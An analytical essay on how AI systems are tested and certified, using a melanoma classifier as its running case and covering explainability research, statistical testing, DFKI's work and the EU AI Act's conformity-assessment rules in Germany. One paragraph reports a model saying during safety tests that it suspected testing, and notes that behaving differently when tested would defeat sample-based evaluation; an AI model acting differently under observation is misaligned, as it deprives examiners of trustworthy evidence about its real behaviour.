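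In the larger collection, the network's numbers distinguished images with each feature from images without it better than chance. Irregular streaks, atypical pigment networks and blue-whitish veils counted towards melanoma and against ordinary moles, consistent with medical textbooks. Results were weaker in the smaller collection, where many features did little better than random labels, probably because there were so few examples (only 25 images showed regression structures, for instance). The researchers left out any feature whose presence the network's numbers identified with less than 55% accuracy.

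This is good evidence that the network had learned something medically sensible. But the researchers tested only for features on their list, so the network may also have relied on something irrelevant, such as a ruler at the edge of the picture. The TCAV score also measures only how often a feature shifts the result in one direction, not how strongly. And a network can use all the right features and still miss too many melanomas.

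Lucieri and colleagues later built ExAID, which turns such features into short texts for doctors. According to *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023), the texts grade the evidence for each feature as absent, moderate or strong, and the system shows where in the image it found the features. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), a study from outside DFKI, tested how explanations affect clinicians. The 116 participants diagnosed images first alone, then with an AI's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. The title mentions gains in trust and confidence, which do not necessarily mean more correct diagnoses.

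### Should testing come before explanation?

Nessler and colleagues would put the test on 800 melanomas ahead of all of this. They argue for *functional trustworthiness*, the view that an AI system deserves trust "first and foremost" because of correct statistical testing on random samples from a precisely defined domain. They compare this to randomised trials of medicines. They consider human oversight, logging and protection against attacks important but secondary. One of the three, Doms, works for TÜV Austria, which sells such audits, but this has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

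Krüger started with explanations, using the example of a doctor who needs reasons to give a patient. For a skin classifier, Nessler and colleagues seem right to put testing first. If the classifier misses a third of melanomas on darker skin, a test with enough such cases will reveal it, which no explanation of a single diagnosis can do. Schweighofer and colleagues go further and call it a mistake to offer users explanations as a sign of how far to trust a prediction. They recommend uncertainty estimates for that purpose and use explanations to find faults, because current explanation methods cannot establish that a model uses the right features.

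Statistical testing, however, needs very large samples to rule out rare failures. An examiner needs about 30,000 cases without any failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases. Testing that many cases may be practical for a skin classifier, but it may not be for a robot that could fall on someone, so a proof would be valuable there.

### Four guarantees and a walking robot

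CERTAIN, the Center for European Research in Trusted AI, is a consortium that legally belongs to DFKI and works on guarantees and certification for AI. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes four kinds of guarantee:

- **By design:** developers build mechanisms for reliability into the model from the start.
- **By tools:** testers examine the system under different conditions.
- **By insight:** visualisation and analysis help people understand how it works.
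- **By interaction:** human feedback becomes part of the system's learning process.

"Guarantee" is too strong a word for some of these. Tools can produce a checkable statement, such as "at least 91% of melanomas in this population". The insight that Lucieri and colleagues provide helps an examiner find faults but gives no upper limit on how many remain. Retraining a system on feedback can improve it, but any retraining invalidates the earlier test.

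A proof covers every case in its scope, which a test does not, and it is the strongest guarantee that design can offer. DFKI's VeryHuman project seeks such a proof for humanoid robots. A robot cannot practise millions of steps without breaking something, so the researchers combine simulation with methods from control theory to build an abstract model of walking. They can then prove, for example, that the modelled robot will recover its balance from every starting position within certain limits.

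DFKI writes that this proves the robot will behave safely and stably "in any situation", which is too strong. The proof is about an abstract model of walking, which has to simplify, and DFKI does not say what the model leaves out. If it assumes a firm floor and motors that deliver the force they should, the proof does not cover a loose rug or a worn joint. Someone still has to test whether the assumptions hold where the robot will walk.

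A mathematician can define "does not fall over", but nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a melanoma, so for melanoma there is no statement to prove.

### Learned models joined to logic

More broadly, DFKI hopes for "neuro-explicit" AI, its name for combining learning with formal knowledge, which Krüger also recommends. DFKI's *AI Action Summit*, from February 2025, argues that generative models have "fundamental limitations": they are probabilistic, do not master "deep symbolic generalisation", and are weak in transparency, explainability and security. It cites "European research" for this but names no studies.

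The claim about symbolic generalisation was too sweeping even then. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step and reject faulty ones, but the learned part of the system has to find the correct steps.

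The same case supports the other half of DFKI's argument. People can accept AlphaProof's proofs without trusting the system or understanding how it works, because Lean verifies them. Pairing a learned system with explicit logic gives a guarantee here that the learned system alone could not. But DFKI also wants to build explicit knowledge about the world into AI systems, and AlphaProof's success is little evidence that this would help outside mathematics.

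Pairing a learned model with explicit rules helps less in medicine. The AI in the study of 116 clinicians was a simple example. A learned model looked for melanoma characteristics, and an explicit rule diagnosed melanoma if the model found at least two. Anyone can check the rule, but if the model mistakes a hair for an irregular streak, applying the rule correctly can still give a wrong diagnosis. Only a test on real patients will show how often that happens.

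### Models without a fixed use

The procedure depends on a defined domain. A general-purpose language model has none, so examiners have no population of cases to sample. Schweighofer and colleagues leave models without a specific intended use to future work. Nessler and colleagues think examiners can test a chatbot's answers to typical first prompts, but not what it may produce once a user keeps rephrasing a request to get a particular answer. Examiners can learn little from a random sample about how easily such a user can find an exception.

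A partial solution is to test the application instead of the model. If a clinic uses a language model only to sort referral letters by urgency, the examiner can specify which letters the system will handle, sample 800 urgent ones and count how many the system marks as urgent. The result applies only to the model version and instructions that the clinic uses, so using the same model to advise patients about their moles requires a new test.

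A newer problem, which a narrower domain does not solve, is that sampling assumes a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is reasonable for a skin classifier, which cannot tell a test image from a patient's, but a language model sometimes can tell when it is being tested. When Anthropic released its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had sometimes said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. Such remarks alone do not show that the model behaved differently as a result, but examiners can no longer assume that it didn't. A larger sample doesn't help, since it only measures behaviour under test more precisely. Samples from real use, such as letters the clinic has already processed, would be better evidence, but they become available only after the system is in use.

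## Who should inspect AI systems

Three parties could run a test like the one for the skin classifier: the company that built the classifier, the hospital that wants to buy it, or an outside body with no stake in either. *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, a 2020 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel for the expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, calls these options first-, second- and third-party assessment.

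The provider, as the AI Act calls the company that develops an AI system, knows the system best. It has the training data, the abandoned versions and the complaints from early users, but it also wants to sell the product. Even an honest provider can miss its own mistakes. For example, developers who include the same patients in their training and test data will believe the inflated test score themselves.

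A hospital can test the classifier on its own patients with its own cameras, which gives it the results it most needs. But it seldom sees the training data, and once it has paid for a tool, it has a motive to defend the purchase. Some customers are also barely harmed by errors. If an employer's software rejects a good applicant, the applicant suffers and the employer may never find out. A public authority can demand documents and has nothing to sell, but it usually gets involved only after the product is on the market.

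An outside body can compare many systems and earns nothing from their sale. But providers usually choose and pay their inspector, so a body known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one. The state therefore has to inspect these bodies too.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

The AI Act makes little use of outside inspection. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the original legal text on conformity assessment. The European Union amended part of that text in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus regulation, which also postponed the high-risk requirements. In these rules, a *notified body* is an organisation that the state has authorised to assess products.

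| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | From |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or common specifications | the provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
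| AI in products such as medical devices | whoever product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that assesses its own system works largely from its own files, and no outsider has to inspect the system before it goes on sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system complies, and checks the design and development process.

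In 2024 Krüger said that every high-risk application undergoes an examination before use. This is true only if an examination by the provider counts, and such examinations will not be legally required until December 2027. The Act requires no independent inspection of software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The provider also makes the first judgement on whether such a system is high-risk. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and a provider that claims this exemption must document its reasons and show them to authorities on request.

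Krüger's own examples get more outside inspection. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body for diagnostic software, and that body will also have to check the AI Act's requirements. Self-driving cars come under vehicle approval law, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. Heesen and colleagues explain that in Germany the TÜV inspection companies carry out type approval at the request of the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The Omnibus has now moved machinery into the same group as cars, probably including robots like the one DFKI is teaching to walk. The Commission has to write AI requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

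Standards will probably reduce independent inspection. Providers of biometric systems have to go to a notified body as long as there are no harmonised standards for these systems and the Commission has written no common specifications. Once the standards exist, a provider that follows them may assess itself. Some product laws similarly let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Under the European Union's Omnibus, manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they also follow standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements. They cannot do so yet, because only a quality management standard is in force. Krüger reasonably wants standards so that companies can find out whether they comply, but the same standards will let more companies assess their own compliance.

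The European Commission can extend outside inspection to hiring, credit and the other self-assessed uses without a new law. It has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the inspections. The second condition suggests that these uses are self-assessed partly because there are too few inspectors, which is unrelated to how dangerous the systems are.

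### Who inspects the inspectors in Germany

The EU's deadline for naming national authorities was 2 August 2025. The German cabinet adopted its draft law to implement the EU's AI Act only on 11 February 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). It took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the deadline.

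The law makes the network regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2026) the main market surveillance authority and the central office for complaints. Authorities that already supervise a sector, such as BaFin in finance, continue to do so. Market surveillance means checking products already on the market rather than approving them beforehand. As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply, but the Bundesnetzagentur can enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules.

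Supervising the state's own AI is harder. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) sets up an independent chamber to supervise AI in areas such as law enforcement, border control and justice. Its three members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents, who take no instructions and report to the Bundestag every year. The federal states, however, supervise the AI that their own public bodies use. Supervision is weaker for taxes, because if the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal revenue authority's software breaks the AI Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can enforce anything. If they do not agree by a deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises its own administration.

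When an inspection company wants to become a notified body for biometric systems, Germany's accreditation body DAkkS assesses its competence and keeps monitoring it afterwards. The BSI then provisionally decides whether the company meets the AI Act's conditions, and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The authorisation takes effect only if none of them objects, and the BSI can limit it in time or attach conditions. For medical devices and other products, the authorities that already approve inspectors under product law do this work.

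Bodies already authorised under product law may assess high-risk AI for now, if authorities have checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Union has drawn up codes that limit what each body may assess, by product and by technology. These limits matter because experience inspecting lifts does not qualify a body to assess language models. A body authorised for systems that process images would need a different code for generative AI.

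### Could DFKI be an independent assessor?

DFKI's own candidate for inspecting AI systems is its Laboratory for Certification and Digital Sovereignty. According to DFKI's *CertLab*, the lab is to house the institute's AI assessment programme and promote the development and use of certification criteria meant to protect the security, privacy and autonomy of everyone an AI system affects. The lab also intends to examine whether people can control a system, whether its results can be explained and whether it is fair.

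CertLab's record so far is in IT security. DFKI says it has run a facility for almost 20 years that evaluates the security of IT products used in critical infrastructure. For AI, DFKI names no clients or completed assessments. The security experience is still relevant, since security evaluators also work through a fixed list of criteria and document each result. But estimating how many melanomas a classifier misses takes a different skill from testing whether an intruder can get into a product.

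Independence is the harder problem. Article 31 of the AI Act bars a notified body, its top management and its assessors from direct involvement in developing high-risk AI systems, and requires the body to be independent of the provider's competitors. DFKI works on medical AI, takes development contracts from industry and has technology companies on its supervisory board. It could hardly inspect a skin classifier that competes with one of its own projects, and some customers would doubt its verdict on a product from a company represented on its board. Holding both roles in one legal entity would probably disqualify DFKI as a notified body in fields where it develops systems, but a separate company with its own management might qualify.

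DFKI does not describe any separation of roles at CertLab. It does not say, for example, whether the lab would turn away the institute's industrial partners or keep its assessors out of development projects. It may well have internal rules on this, since accredited laboratories normally need them, but a hospital that relies on a certificate should be able to read those rules.

The argument for involving DFKI despite its conflict of interest is its expertise. In 2020 Heesen and colleagues found that not all existing inspection bodies knew enough about AI and that they often lacked the tools to test it. They wanted research institutes to develop test tools, provide test environments, train examiners and help with technically difficult cases. This supporting role seems better for DFKI. German IT security already works similarly, with laboratories testing a product and the BSI deciding whether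 to certify it. If DFKI supplied methods and measurements while someone else made the decision, its conflict of interest would matter less. It would still need to avoid testing its partners' products, because testers can also favour a client.

### Which systems are worth certifying

No country has enough inspectors for every AI system, and most do not need inspection. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *3 Questions for Jörn Müller-Quade*, the cryptographer and co-author of the white paper says that an algorithm that recommends the wrong music does not need a certificate. He would certify systems where more is at stake, such as those in medical technology and autonomous driving.

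Heesen and colleagues use the term *criticality* for what is at stake. It rises with the harm a system could do, and as people have less chance to avoid the system, switch off a function or choose another product. It also depends on the setting, so a robot vacuum cleaner is fairly harmless unless it sends data about the household to its manufacturer. They see no need to certify spam filters. They would require certification for an algorithm that allocates university places, and they would have a public authority certify credit scoring by companies with great market power. Self-driving cars would need state approval, and the state might ban or restrict remote biometric identification.

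The AI Act follows the same general idea but is more lenient in two of these cases. It treats credit scoring and the allocation of university places as high-risk but lets providers assess their own systems. The white paper's rule is better because applicants cannot opt out of these systems and have no way to check them.

Below the threshold, companies can use voluntary labels. Müller-Quade argues that a certificate helps customers who cannot judge a system themselves and rewards conscientious manufacturers. But Heesen and colleagues point out that anyone can invent and award a quality seal. They mention a seal from the German AI association KI-Bundesverband, whose members commit to principles such as transparency and data protection. They call its criteria a starting point that is not yet comprehensive enough. Heesen and colleagues want a few seals, valid across Europe, with penalties for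 misuse.

Weak labels also hurt the companies that take inspection seriously. If customers cannot tell an inspected product from one with a label its maker awarded itself, the manufacturer who paid for an inspection gets nothing for the money. A voluntary scheme such as the MISSION KI quality standard, in which companies grade their own evidence, can help them find gaps in their work, but it should not look like a certificate to customers.

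The most common objection to compulsory certification is its cost, which burdens small firms most. Heesen and colleagues accept that certification can keep start-ups out of a market. The European Union's Omnibus reduces the burden somewhat by letting small firms submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and simplify parts of their quality management. By August 2027, each member state must also have a regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision. The Bundesnetzagentur is setting up Germany's sandbox, mainly for small and medium-sized firms.

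These measures reduce paperwork, but they don't reduce the number of test cases a company needs. A start-up needs as many melanomas as a large manufacturer to show that its classifier finds 90% of them, and a smaller sample would protect patients less. Public money for collecting fresh test cases would help more than lower requirements. The white paper makes a similar proposal, calling on politicians to fund test environments and pilot inspections.

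### When the certified system changes

An AI system can change so much that its certificate no longer describes it years before the certificate expires. The European Commission's text of Article 43 therefore requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exception is sensible if the plan sets limits that somebody can check, such as a minimum detection rate that a new version must reach before it goes into use, and does not merely announce further improvement.

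Too much recertification also does harm. In acatech's *Certification of AI* (2020), Müller-Quade says that companies sometimes stop developing IT systems because recertifying them costs too much. Patients are then left with the worse version. He concludes that a good certificate should stay valid regardless of technological progress. A test result cannot do this, because the examiner tested only one version. A certificate for the company's development process can remain valid after an update, as Heesen and colleagues suggest, but it does not show that the updated classifier still finds melanomas.

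More usefully, they also propose that learning systems in critical uses go back for inspection at regular intervals, as cars do. The intervals could grow if nothing went wrong. When a company replaces one component, the inspector might examine only that component, though replacing it can also disrupt the parts around it. The inspector could also keep a frozen copy of the certified version and compare it with the current one.

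The frozen copy is particularly helpful for a classifier, because the inspector can run both versions on the same new images. Suppose each version finds 744 of 800 melanomas, but the new one misses 30 that the old one found and finds 30 that the old one missed. The inspector can look at the 30 newly missed melanomas, and if most of them are on darker skin, the update has made the product worse for patients with darker skin.

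The AI Act's transition rules give companies a reason to avoid updates. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Union, one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same model. A company could therefore launch its hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without ever assessing it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Most software companies do update their products, so the exemption will probably cover fewer systems over time.

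### What the inspector gets to see

An examiner who can only send inputs to a system can measure its error rate, but cannot check which patients are missing from the training data or inspect the model to find out why it failed.

Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies full access to training and test data where they need it. They can demand further tests and run their own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. They can access the model itself, including its parameters, only after other methods have failed, and they must give reasons. The European Union's Omnibus also applies these provisions to AI in medical devices and similar products.

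But the provider may not have what the inspector asks for. A small company that builds a medical tool on someone else's language model has no access to that model's training data. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. However, when a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer has no duty to help if it clearly ruled out such use beforehand. Krüger's complaint about closed models therefore still applies, even if the inspector has full legal powers over the company that sells the tool.

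An inspector may see evidence that never becomes public, and everyone else then has to trust the inspector's judgement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises some AI systems itself. Under the European Union's Omnibus, it must publish its decisions against companies and name the companies, but it must also take account of their interest in keeping information confidential.

Such secrecy can be justified when the evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable, but it is harder to justify for a skin classifier's test results. An inspector can keep the training data and the model confidential and still publish how many melanomas the classifier missed, in which patients and with which camera. A competitor would learn very little about how to build a classifier from those results.
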